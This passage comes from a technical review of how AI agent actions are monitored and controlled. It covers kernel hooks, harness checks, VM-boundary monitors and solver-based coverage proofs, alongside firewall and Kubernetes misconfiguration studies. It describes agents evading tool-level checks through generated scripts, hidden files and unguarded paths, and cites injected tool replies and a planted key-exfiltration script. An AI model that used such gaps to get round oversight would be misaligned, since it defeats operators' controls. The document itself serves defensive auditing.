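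The harness checks and ActPlane each covered seven actions, with no overlap. Running both would presumably have covered 14 of the 15, and the network filter would have stopped the UDP message. Nobody ran that combination, but the lack of overlap is the best evidence in the data for placing controls at different layers.

The results give less support to the table's kernel column. Toyoda and colleagues say that the runs confirmed their derived outcomes, because they treat that column as the most a kernel control could cover. On a stricter reading, the runs did not confirm the column, since it lists HTTP and local tool calls as checked in the kernel and the only product they tried checked neither. The figure "13 of 15" describes what a control placed in the kernel could check, so an auditor still needs the list of hooks for the product and version in use.

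A kernel control can also fail to start. ActPlane did not load on two of the Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they kept the test machine on a version where it worked. On a production machine, a routine kernel update could stop the control from loading. The forbidden-action test would reveal this at the next start.

### How far the results reach

The measurements cover four paths. The entries for the other 11, including every "depends", come from reasoning about the designs. That reasoning is mostly convincing, because a gateway cannot evaluate a request that never arrives, but nobody has measured those paths with guardscope.

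The analysis also assumes a single agent. Toyoda and colleagues argue that an operator can apply a control to each agent separately, and that agents communicate over network channels already on the list. This argument is weakest for subagents, because whether a check follows delegated work depends on where the operator attached it, as with the OpenAI guardrails. The guardscope workload included no delegation.

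The runs also did not test whether the controls allow and deny the right actions. In the kernel run, one action was checked and denied, and Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge that a single denial doesn't establish that enforcement works. They did not test the controls against anyone trying to bypass them.

Linking kernel events to agent actions was easier in the test than it would be in production, because the runner started with a list of which file or address each action would touch. A live fleet has no such list, and the kernel sensor also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

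### Coverage against meaning

How much the kernel's lack of context matters depends on the policy. The kernel needs only a file's path to enforce a policy that bars the refund agent from opening that file, but it has no information relevant to a policy about whether a customer asked for the refund.

Zheng and colleagues put numbers on this by studying the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. They found 1,361 policies:

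| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| A single system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| A sequence of events or a flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |

Kernel hooks can enforce the last two kinds, which make up 45% of the total. The figure comes from coding projects and may be lower for an agent that handles refunds, whose rules more often concern customers and amounts.

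For policies that do concern system events, tool-level checks performed badly when the action happened outside the tool call. Zheng and colleagues had an agent write three violations of each of 38 such policies: one direct, one run through a script, and one hidden in a file that looked harmless. Three tool-level controls detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations, and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes the same weakness in application logs, which may omit operations by generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes.

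These results are consistent with guardscope's finding that ActPlane missed every tool call. The ActPlane benchmark used violations that end in a system event, such as a commit or a file write, which ActPlane's hooks watch. guardscope also included calls to tool servers. Each benchmark makes one layer look weak because the actions it tests happen at the other layer.

ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules active, and by less than 8.4% in the worst case, a large software build with 100 rules. Refusals without explanations were a bigger problem than this slowdown. When Zheng and colleagues removed ActPlane's explanations, the agent corrected itself after 31.4% of detected violations, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason. Most false alarms came from rules that were too broad. Matching on a program's name also misses substitutes, as matching on a tool's name does.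 A rule about `git` doesn't match a different program that does the same job, although hooks on files and connections still record that program's effects.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, in which a tool returns a well-formed reply that contains a malicious instruction. No system-call policy forbids reading it, and a later file write based on it looks like any other write. The paper also quotes Microsoft's description of its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agents, so an auditor should ask what stops a faulty agent from interfering with it. *AgentKernel* proposes a new layer that connects an agent's declared intentions to its system calls. It argues for this layer mainly on architectural grounds, and ActPlane's test results are better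 evidence that such a connection is practical.

### A withdrawn claim of full coverage

Coverage claims depend on a count of the paths, and the count can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. Sandboxed agents reach the system only through functions the kernel provides. An earlier version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision after rebuilding the test and recounting.

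| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No decision needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **All** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

The 10 paths that need no decision either read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The six ungated paths do reach resources. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data and pass messages. Son plans to add checks to them later.

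Coverage is 73% of all paths, or 88% of the 49 paths that need a decision. For the first two rows alone, it is 100% of the paths that need one. Son's abstract describes all 18 sandbox functions as mediated, but in the recount, three of them are unmediated. None of these figures is dishonest, but a buyer who saw only "100%" would not know about the six system calls. An auditor should ask which paths are behind any percentage and why each uncounted path needs no check.

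The new count also has limits. Son wrote both the system and the test, ran the test during a single boot, and included only synchronous calls. The guarantee also assumes the sandbox's compiler has no flaw that would let an agent's code escape. Still, the published list, with its six acknowledged gaps, is more useful than the round number it replaced.

Son's tests also show that a gateway can make wrong decisions even when every call reaches the enforcement point. All 101 sample tool calls reached it, and 37 of them were dangerous. The gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and let seven through, and it blocked nine harmless ones.

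### Isolation that leaves no other channel

Instead of adding a check to each path, an operator can remove the paths. *Kairos* runs the whole agent, including its harness and any programs it starts, inside a small virtual machine with three ways out:

- **Files.** The agent works on a view of the project directory. The original stays unchanged, and every modification goes into a separate layer on the host.
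- **Network.** A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy on the host, which decrypts each request and can hold it.
- **Control.** The user's task enters, and the agent's answer leaves, through a terminal connection.

Tool calls, shell commands and scripts that the agent wrote earlier all reach the monitor as file or network operations. The operator doesn't have to list the paths an action can take inside the machine, because it can only affect anything outside through these operations. The same is true of background processes and local helpers, although they can still run.

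The monitor can release, refuse or hold an action at the boundary. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs before every commit. The policy can't establish that the script is safe, because it came from an untrusted page, but refusing all such scripts would break many legitimate projects. The monitor therefore stores the change in the separate layer and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and a second language model, which decides what happens to held actions, discards the script.

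This arrangement adds a small delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The second model increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack. Without that model, when the monitor refused any action it could not clear under the policy, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1% when the monitor could hold actions for a decision. Held actions also interfere with later steps. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks that continued after one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued after two or more kept 62%.

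Like a kernel check, the monitor has no access to tool names, so the operator has to rewrite rules about tools in terms of files, addresses and data. *Kairos* acknowledges that only some tool-level rules can be rewritten this way, and recommends tool-level checks as a complement.

On AgentDojo, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, but the experiment did not test the virtual machine boundary. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine to watch, and an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The result is therefore evidence that the policy and the second model work. The claim that nothing gets around the monitor depends on the design and on the assumption that the virtual machine has no other channel.

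The monitor decrypts and logs traffic to the company that provides the language model, but by design lets it through without evaluating it, because the agent could not run otherwise. If the agent uses tools hosted by that company, this traffic would trigger actions that take effect outside the monitor's reach. An auditor should check whether hosted tools are enabled before accepting that the boundary is complete.

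Ghosh's Tracekit Box applies the same idea more strictly to the network. Its virtual machine has no network card, and the host machine looks up all domain names, so the agent cannot make DNS queries, which removes the path in the OpenAI incident. Every outgoing connection needs a signed decision from a service that the agent can't reach. A connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The agent holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the host machine substitutes the real ones in requests to approved addresses. When the job ends, the system decides whether to copy back each changed file.

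According to Ghosh, the system logs only what crosses the machine's boundary, not each process that a command starts inside it. It controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what the agent sends them, so an approved host that fetches material for its callers could pass data on. The system is an early version that passes its 13 end-to-end checks, but it supports only one host and leaves out a recommended layer of protection around the virtual machine software.

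Operators can also close part of the gap without moving the agent into a virtual machine. Khan's SoundGate can rely on kernel rules that force network traffic through its gate, so the operator doesn't have to trust every tool to connect voluntarily. Those rules cover only the network, so a tool could still affect other programs through shared files, shared memory or local messages unless the operator restricts these separately. The refund agent, for example, could write payment instructions to a shared folder where another program picks them up. That program would then send the payment from a process that no agent policy selects.

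## What firewall and access-control studies found

Most measurements of agent controls so far come from test systems, such as guardscope with its 15 fixed actions. Since the early 2000s, researchers have counted errors in the firewall rules that companies were using. A firewall compares each packet of network traffic with a list of rules that select packets by source, destination and type of service, much as a selector picks out agents and tools. Other researchers have looked for similar errors in electronic door locks and Kubernetes applications.

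### Wool's surveys of corporate firewalls

Companies rarely show outsiders their firewall rules, so Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, had only a small sample. It consisted of 37 rule sets for one product, Check Point's FireWall-1, which organisations in finance, telecommunications, health care and other fields supplied in 2000 and 2001. Wool didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do, or even which machines were web servers. The survey therefore counts only settings that break well-established guidelines, as an outside auditor might. There are 12 of them:

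- The firewall has no rule protecting it from unauthorised access, or administrators can manage it over an insecure protocol, from more than five machines, or from outside the company (four errors).
- Built-in rules let DNS lookups over TCP, DNS lookups over UDP, or ICMP diagnostic messages travel from anywhere to anywhere (three errors).
- Traffic can cross the firewall to Windows file sharing (NetBIOS) or to Unix remote procedure calls, both of which attackers had often exploited (two errors).
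- A named group of addresses includes machines on both sides of the firewall, a rule lets any service in, or a rule lets traffic out to any destination (three errors).

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had at least one rule that let any service in, and about as many allowed insecure access to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just a single error.

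The two most common errors concerned what a name covers. In FireWall-1, an "object" is a named set of addresses that rules can refer to, much like a selector. Administrators usually write a rule on the assumption that an object lies entirely inside or entirely outside the company, so the rule has unintended effects if the object includes addresses on both sides. "Any destination" causes a similar problem. Letting employees reach any destination sounds like ordinary internet access, but it also gives them unrestricted access to the company's public servers if those servers have their own connection to the firewall. A rule that lets an agent use "any tool" would likewise widen whenever somebody connected a new tool server.

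Wool also tested whether complicated rule sets contain more errors, using this measure of complexity:

$$RC = R + O + \frac{i(i-1)}{2}$$

Here $R$ is the number of rules, $O$ the number of named objects and $i$ the number of network interfaces. The last term counts the pairs of networks between which traffic can pass. A firewall close to the sample's averages, with 144 rules, 968 objects and four interfaces, has a complexity of 1,118. The best fit to the data was

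$$\text{errors} \approx \ln(RC) + 1.5$$

which predicts about 8.5 of the 12 errors for that firewall. Every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, although two others in that range had six or more.

The follow-up survey, Wool's *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's. It looked for 36 errors that can occur in either product. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule allowing any service to any destination, and 42% let in NetBIOS, which many internet worms had used to spread. The new complexity measure for Check Point firewalls was $R \times i + O$, which gives more weight to the number of interfaces. For Cisco firewalls, Wool used the number of lines in the configuration file, minus 50 for standard text. With this measure, $FC$, the fit was

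$$\text{errors} \approx 8\log_{10}(FC) - 10$$

or 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. A tenfold rise in complexity thus goes with about 2.3 more errors out of 12 in the first survey and 8 more out of 36 in the second, roughly a fifth of the list each time.

Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage, and recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. But the way both surveys count errors can explain at least part of the correlation between complexity and errors. They record only whether each type of error occurs, not how many rules contain it. If every rule has the same small chance $p$ of containing a given error, the chance that at least one of $n$ rules contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, that is about 10% for 10 rules and 63% for 100, even if the administrators were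 equally careful. Large rule sets still need more attention, but the surveys don't establish that people write worse rules as a set grows.

The sample may also be worse than average, because these companies had chosen to pay for an audit or for auditing software. Wool co-founded a company that sells such software.

Newer firewall software reduced errors only where it changed a default. In Wool's 2004 survey, the average number of errors fell from 9.63 in older versions to 7.17 from version 4.1 onwards. That version switched off three broad built-in rules by default and added a setup wizard that could prevent two more errors. These changes could have removed five errors per firewall but removed only about half that many, probably because companies that upgraded kept their old rules and the upgrade preserved their insecure settings. The second survey counted only errors in rules that administrators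 write themselves, and newer versions had no fewer of those. Because upgrades can preserve old settings, an auditor who reads that an agent gateway has a safer default should check whether the policies in use were created on that version or carried over from an earlier one.

### Rules that interfere with each other

Rules that look reasonable individually can cause problems in combination, because many firewalls apply only the first rule that matches a packet. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines five such anomalies for firewalls that deny any packet no rule accepts. In the table, rule $r$ comes before rule $s$, $M(r)$ is the set of packets that $r$ matches, and $T$ is the set of packets that can pass through the firewall.

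| Anomaly | Condition | Actions of the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | $M(s) \subseteq M(r)$, so $s$ never takes effect | Different |
| Generalisation | $M(r) \subset M(s)$, so $r$ is an exception to $s$ | Different |
| Correlation | $M(r)$ and $M(s)$ overlap, but neither contains the other | Different |
| Redundancy | One rule could go without changing any outcome | Same |
| Irrelevance | $M(r) \cap T = \varnothing$, so $r$ can never match anything | Only one rule involved |

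Al-Shaer and colleagues call shadowing a critical error. They treat generalisation and correlation as warnings, because an administrator may well want to block one laptop and then allow the rest of its network.

Suppose a firewall stands between a company's office network and its servers:

| Order | Action | From | To | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | office network | payment server | web |
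| 2 | deny | guest laptops on the office network | payment server | web |
| 3 | deny | warehouse | backup site | any |
| 4 | accept | office network | mail server | email |

Rule 1 shadows rule 2. A packet from a guest laptop matches rule 1 first, so guests can reach the payment server. Swapping the two rules would fix this. Rule 3 is irrelevant because the warehouse connects to the backup site over its own line, which doesn't pass through this firewall. The rule blocks nothing, although anyone reading the list would think the route was closed.

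The same mistakes can occur at a gateway that reads its rules in order and controls which tools agents may use:

| Order | Action | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | `env=prod` | tools whose name starts with ledger |
| 2 | deny | `env=prod` and `tier=trial` | `ledger_post` |
| 3 | deny | all | shell commands |
| 4 | allow | `env=prod` | `invoice_read` |

Trial agents can post to the ledger because rule 1 matches their calls first. Rule 3 is irrelevant because shell commands run on the agent's own machine and never reach the gateway.

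Whether shadowing occurs depends on how a product combines its rules. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` always takes precedence, so rule 2 would work anywhere in the list. In agentgateway, an older policy can cancel part of a newer, stricter one, much as rule 1 cancels rule 2 here. Irrelevance doesn't depend on order, and an auditor can find it in any of these systems.

Checking for anomalies would not reveal the refund agent's wrong label. Al-Shaer and colleagues prove that their list of conflicts is complete, but the list covers only problems with existing rules. An agent labelled `env=production` matches none of the rules about ledgers and invoices, and the check does not report this as an anomaly.

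To find out how often people write anomalous rules, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to turn written security requirements into firewall rules. One exercise required about 40 rules for a single firewall, and the other about 90 for three firewalls.

| Administrator's experience | Anomalous rules, one firewall | Anomalous rules, three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
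| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Many of these rules were merely redundant, so the percentages overstate the danger, and 12 people is a small sample. Still, the results give some reason to doubt Wool's advice to split up large firewalls. At every level of experience, the share of anomalous rules was higher with three firewalls than with one, since a rule on one firewall can also conflict with a rule on another. The exercise with three firewalls was also longer, which may explain some of the difference. But an operator who replaces one large gateway with several small ones will probably need to check them against each other.

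### Mining access logs for missing permissions

A policy can also refuse something it should allow. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems*, tried to predict such mistakes before they inconvenienced anyone. Their data covered 10,911 access attempts in Grey, an experimental system that 29 people used to open 25 doors with their phones.

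They used association rule mining, which looks for patterns such as "people who open doors A and B also open door D". The confidence of a pattern is the share of people matching its first half who also match its second:

$$\text{confidence}(A \wedge B \rightarrow D) = \frac{\text{users who opened } A, B \text{ and } D}{\text{users who opened } A \text{ and } B}$$

Suppose four students have opened their shared office, and three of them have also opened the lab. The pattern "office, therefore lab" has 75% confidence, and the method predicts that the fourth student should also have access to the lab. The system can then ask somebody with authority over the lab to grant access before the student needs it. A pattern with 100% confidence has no exceptions, so it produces no predictions.

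Some patterns are misleading. If an outer door is close to a professor's office, the professor and a few students may be its main users, and the system might suggest giving everyone who uses the door access to the office. Bauer and colleagues therefore scored each pattern by whether people accepted the suggestions based on it and dropped the low-scoring ones.

The researchers tested the method by replaying the access log. To record the intended policy, they asked the people in charge of each door whom they would be willing to let in. With a minimum confidence of 40%, the method predicted 58% of this policy. In the original log, 212 accesses were delayed while somebody changed the policy, 21 of them for over an hour. The predictions would have reduced the number of delayed accesses by 43%.

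This method finds missing permissions, whereas a coverage gap is a missing restriction. An auditor could adapt it to find coverage gaps by mining a list of agents and the policies attached to them. If 19 of the 20 agents that can make payments have the approval policy, the twentieth is worth checking. Bauer and colleagues didn't test this use, and it would fail if most payment agents lacked the policy, because the agents without it would then look normal. It would also miss any agent absent from the data. Bauer and colleagues found that removing up to a fifth of the data had little effect on their ability to detect other misconfigurations. This doesn't help an auditor much, because the agent they need to find is often one that nobody recorded.

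*Baaz*, by Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, describes a system that works from permission settings instead of access history. It alerts administrators to possible security problems and to access that may be wrongly blocked, so it is closer to what an auditor of agents needs.

A missing permission can also lead people to loosen restrictions too far. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators deal with access-denied errors and found that many security misconfigurations resulted from trial and error in working around the denial. An engineer who restarts forty stopped agents by permitting every tool is doing much the same thing. Xu et al. partly blame error messages that don't give administrators enough information to find the right fix.

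### Missing and mismatched policies in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a closer comparison for agents than a firewall is, because people write the labels that its policies select. An agent may have no `env` label, whereas every packet has a source and a destination address. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications from six organisations. The study analysed each application's configuration files, installed it in an empty cluster to find out which network ports it actually opened, and searched for labels that clashed between applications. It found 634 network misconfigurations, and 90% of the applications had at least one.

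| Misconfiguration | Number found |
|---|---|
| Application has no active network policy | 241 |
| Unrelated programs or services share or target the same labels | 57 |
| Program uses the host machine's network, where network policies don't apply | 11 |
| Service has a selector that matches nothing | 0 |

The other 325 concerned ports, such as a port that was open but that the configuration didn't mention.

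Many of the 241 applications without an active policy included one that was switched off. Bitnami, which publishes ready-made Kubernetes packages, supplied 158 of the applications. Of these, 48 included a network policy, but only two had one switched on by default. Some publishers told the researchers that users should write their own policies because their needs differ. Users, however, may expect the package to be safe as it comes. The same could happen when an organisation installs someone else's agent or tool server, with the publisher and the organisation each expecting the other to supply the policy.

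Organisations that wrote applications for their own use did much better. Only two of Wikimedia's 27 applications lacked an active network policy, and none of the European Environment Agency's 19 did. A Wikimedia tool generates network policies from the ports listed in each application's configuration. This suggests that a policy is less likely to be missing when the platform creates it than when each team must remember to, although two organisations are too few to prove it.

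The zero in the table counts only services, which route traffic to a set of programs. The study has no count of network policies whose selectors match nothing. Developers would probably notice this error in a service before publishing it, because every request to the service would fail, but everything keeps working when a network policy has the same error.

A selector can match too much when different components share a label. Two parts of Thanos, a storage system for monitoring data, had the same label, so a service could send requests to the wrong part. An intruder in either part could impersonate the service. Kubernetes doesn't warn about such clashes, and developers who replied to the researchers rated them the most serious of the problems. Among agents, a shared label could give one agent a permission or exemption meant for another.

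Bufalino and colleagues switched on the policies in all 101 applications that had them, and in 18 of these they could still reach misconfigured ports from elsewhere in the cluster. Some strict policies successfully selected programs that used the host machine's network, but had no effect there because no enforcement point was on the path.

Security tools missed most of these problems. Of 11 tools, only Kubescape reported any label clashes, because most of them don't compare objects of different kinds, such as a service and the programs it selects. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024) found that Checkov passes an application if it has a network policy. Checkov doesn't test whether the policy is in the right namespace or contains any rules.

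Policies were missing for 241 applications, or 84% of the sample. This is not an estimate of how many running applications are unprotected, because the researchers tested packages mostly in their default configuration, users may add policies when they install a package, and more than half of the sample came from Bitnami.

### Equifax's expired certificate

Some controls work for a time and then stop. In 2017, attackers obtained personal information about at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the breach in *Data Protection* (2018).

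Equifax had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, and the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. From then on, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

On 13 May 2017, attackers got into an Equifax website where customers could dispute errors in their credit reports. Over 76 days, they ran about 9,000 database queries and took the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. On 29 July, during a routine equipment check, an administrator found that a certificate problem had stopped traffic inspection and replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, and Equifax took the website offline the next day.

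The device was on the right path and was meant to inspect this traffic, so it failed only the third condition for coverage, being in force. It failed open, meaning that it let through encrypted traffic it couldn't inspect. If it had blocked that traffic, customers would have lost the website, but somebody would probably have found the expired certificate within hours. A device that inspects nothing also raises no alarms, so anyone who looks only at its alerts can mistake a year of failure for a year with little suspicious traffic.

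Another gap at Equifax came from relying on an out-of-date list of names. In March, the company emailed its system administrators a warning about the software flaw that the attackers later used. Because the recipient list was out of date, the people responsible for the vulnerable server never got the message. A network scan soon afterwards also missed the flaw on that server.

GAO relied on Equifax's account of events and didn't independently test its security. Equifax also had databases that weren't isolated from each other and passwords stored without encryption, so nobody can tell how much of the theft a working device would have prevented.

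### How well the comparison holds for agents

Wool's surveys show that overly broad rules are common in firewalls that companies rely on. They can't show whether firewalls mostly err by allowing too much, because every error on both lists is one that exposes the firewall or the network behind it. Matching too much is dangerous in a firewall rule that grants access, but the dangerous mistake with agents is often a selector that fails to attach a restriction to an agent it should cover. Wool's percentages therefore don't measure how often a policy misses an agent with a label like `env=production`.

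The complexity formulas don't transfer either, since their coefficients depend on the products and on the list of errors. An operator could still count the rules and selectors at each gateway and audit the most complicated gateways first. Wool's data reasonably support that order, whatever the cause of the correlation between complexity and errors.

The definitions of the rule anomalies apply to any system that reads its rules in order, because they depend only on which requests each rule matches. But the test for irrelevance also requires a map of the paths that lead through the enforcement point. An office network changes slowly enough for someone to keep this map current. An agent's paths can change within minutes, for instance when a harness starts a local tool server or the agent writes a script. Such changes can make earlier results wrong, so the operator would have to repeat the analysis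 whenever an agent gains a tool.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another tool within seconds, because it is trying to finish its task. When a firewall drops a packet, a person or program behind the packet has to make any second attempt by another route. An agent may therefore soon use an unguarded path that employees would rarely discover. Clearer refusals may help, as Xu et al. argue for human administrators and as the ActPlane tests showed for an agent.

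The failures at Equifax and Bitnami transfer most directly to AI agents because they don't depend on anything specific to networks. A check that fails open, or a policy that someone wrote but never switched on, can leave an agent uncovered in the same way. One breach and one study of published packages can't show how common these failures are among agents, but an auditor can still look for both.

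Auditors could also use thresholds, as Wool did when the intended policy was unknown. Wool couldn't tell which machines were meant to be web servers, so the second survey counted it as an error if outside web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses, since few networks have that many web servers. An auditor could similarly flag a rule that lets 200 agents use the payment tool at a company where perhaps a dozen handle payments. A threshold is much less useful for finding a selector that matches too few agents, because someone who doesn't know that there are 12 payment agents would see nothing wrong with a count of 11.

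## Proving that a rule set leaves nothing out

Counting matches helps only if the operator already knows the right total. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can find a missed agent without that number. The operator describes which agents and tool calls are possible and which of them need a policy, and the solver searches for a case that needs a policy but that no policy selects. It either returns an example for the operator to fix or proves that no such case exists for any agent the description allows, including agents nobody has built yet.

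### The coverage query

Let $I(a,c)$ be true when the inventory's constraints allow agent $a$ to make tool call $c$, and let $R(a,c)$ be true when the organisation requires a policy for that call. If $S_1$ to $S_n$ are the selectors of the policies that would meet the requirement, the query is

$$\exists a, c:\quad I(a,c) \wedge R(a,c) \wedge \neg S_1(a,c) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg S_n(a,c)$$

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns an agent and a call that make it true, and that pair is a coverage gap. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such pair exists. The query tests only whether the rules select a policy, so a policy that is in record-only mode, or whose enforcement point the call never reaches, would still count as coverage unless the operator adds those facts to the formula.

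A short script could test every existing agent against the selectors, but it couldn't test every agent that might be created. Ten labels with four possible values each allow 1,048,576 combinations, twenty allow more than a trillion, and people can invent any number of tool names. A solver doesn't have to list the cases because it works directly on the selectors' conditions.

### A worked example

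A company requires approval for every call to a tool that moves money, unless the agent is in development. Its inventory has these constraints:

- Every agent has an `env` label with the value `prod`, `production` or `dev`.
- Every agent has a `tier` label with the value `live` or `trial`.
- The name of every tool that moves money starts with `ledger_`, `pay_` or `refund_`.

Three teams have each written an approval policy:

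| Policy | Agents | Tool names |
|---|---|---|
| A | `env=prod` | start with `ledger_` |
| B | `env!=dev` | start with `pay_` |
| C | `tier=live` | start with `refund_` |

Under the constraints, the query becomes

$$\text{env} \neq \text{dev} \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{env} = \text{prod} \wedge \text{ledger}) \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{env} \neq \text{dev} \wedge \text{pay}) \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{tier} = \text{live} \wedge \text{refund})$$

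Policy B covers every `pay_` call that needs approval, so any gap must involve one of the other two kinds of tool. A `ledger_` call escapes if the agent's `env` is `production`, and a `refund_` call escapes if its `tier` is `trial`. The solver might return this case first:

- `env=production`, `tier=live`, tool `ledger_post`

The example is small enough to show every combination that needs approval:

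| Agent | `ledger_` | `pay_` | `refund_` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prod`, `live` | A | B | C |
| `prod`, `trial` | A | B | – |
| `production`, `live` | – | B | C |
| `production`, `trial` | – | B | – |

The operator repairs policy A by changing `env=prod` to `env!=dev`, then runs the query again. The solver now returns a trial agent with `env=prod` calling `refund_issue`. Changing policy C to `env!=dev` as well closes the last gaps, and on the third run the query is unsatisfiable.

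The operator could also have made the query unsatisfiable without changing policy C. If they believed that trial agents can't reach the refund tools, they could have added this to the inventory's constraints. That fix is legitimate if the belief is true, but otherwise the proof leaves out real trial agents that can reach those tools. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence behind each constraint, especially any that somebody added after seeing a counterexample.

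The repaired rules also depend on the constraint that every agent has an `env` label. If the operator drops that constraint but still wants approval for every agent not labelled `dev`, the query remains unsatisfiable with Kubernetes' `!=`, which matches agents without the label. With agentgateway's `!=`, which doesn't match them, the solver would return an unlabelled agent. A formula that uses the wrong product's meaning of `!=` can therefore prove full coverage for a system with a gap.

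Contradictory constraints are a worse problem. If the inventory lists all agents as `live` on one line and all as `trial` on another, no agent can satisfy both, so the query is unsatisfiable for any set of policies, even an empty one. To guard against this, the operator can first check that the solver finds an agent and call that satisfy $I$ and $R$ alone.

### Decision diagrams and FIREMAN

Firewall researchers developed ways to check a whole rule set long before AI agents existed. One way is to prevent gaps when writing the rules. Gouda and Liu's firewall decision diagrams use a series of questions about a packet, and the branches from each question must cover every possible answer. A program then converts the diagram into an ordered list of rules. If someone designed an agent policy this way, the question about `env` would need branches for `prod`, `dev` and everything else, so the author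 would have to decide what happens to `env=production` before any agent used that label.

Most operators already have rules, so they need a tool that checks an existing list. Yuan, Mai and colleagues, in *FIREMAN*, treat a firewall's configuration as a small program and work out what it does to every possible packet. For each rule in a simple list, FIREMAN computes which packets the earlier rules have left undecided:

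$$\text{remaining}_j = \text{input} \setminus (\text{accepted}_j \cup \text{denied}_j)$$

It stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions about the bits in a packet's header. Comparing a rule with all the earlier rules together reveals problems that comparing rules two at a time would miss. In one of the paper's examples, one deny rule covers half of an address range and a second covers the other half, so a later rule that accepts the whole range never matches a packet.

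FIREMAN also runs a form of the coverage query. It intersects the set of packets that can reach the protected network with a list of forbidden traffic. The firewall should have blocked any packet in the intersection. The default list includes unallocated internet addresses and most of the 12 errors from Wool's first survey.

Yuan and colleagues could obtain only three real configurations:

| Firewall | Rules | Policy violations | Inconsistencies | Inefficiencies |
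|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, first company | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| OpenBSD, university campus | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, second company | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

One of the campus violations closely resembles the case of the refund agent's label. The administrator wrote in a comment that they wanted to deny all unroutable packets. The rules correctly denied three well-known blocks of private addresses, but the list was incomplete. Packets from other unallocated blocks got through because broad rules accepted internet name lookups and clock signals from anywhere.

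The 16 inconsistencies at the first company were probably all harmless. They came from nine rules that made exceptions to each other, and FIREMAN, like Al-Shaer and colleagues, classifies such exceptions only as warnings.

Speed was not a serious obstacle. FIREMAN checked a list of 800 artificial rules in less than three seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of rules. Checking a network of firewalls took longer because a packet can take many routes through it. A network of 20 firewalls, each connected to five others, took almost 20 minutes.

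That extra work finds gaps that can't be found by checking each firewall alone. In one example, an outer and an inner layer each have two firewalls. Two of the routes through them block a certain kind of traffic, but a third route passes through the more permissive firewall in each layer and lets it in. FIREMAN treats every route the wiring allows as possible, because routing can change after a failure. An operator whose agents can reach a tool server through several gateways should do the same.

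Yuan and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every misconfiguration, as they define it, and raises no false alarms. They can prove this because a packet header has a fixed number of bits. A clean report still means only that the firewall blocks everything on the forbidden list.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Often nobody has written down which calls need a policy, so the operator has no $R$ to put into the query. Comparing an edited policy with the previous version avoids the problem:

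$$\exists a, c:\quad I(a,c) \wedge S_{\text{old}}(a,c) \wedge \neg S_{\text{new}}(a,c)$$

Comparing the rules before and after an edit can reveal an agent and a call that the edit would release from the policy. Margrave, an analyser for access-control policies, can make this kind of comparison. This suits reviews because people often find it easier to judge a concrete difference than to specify everything a policy should do. In AWS's example of bulk discounts, comparing what the two versions permit would have shown the author an order that gets a discount only under the new version.

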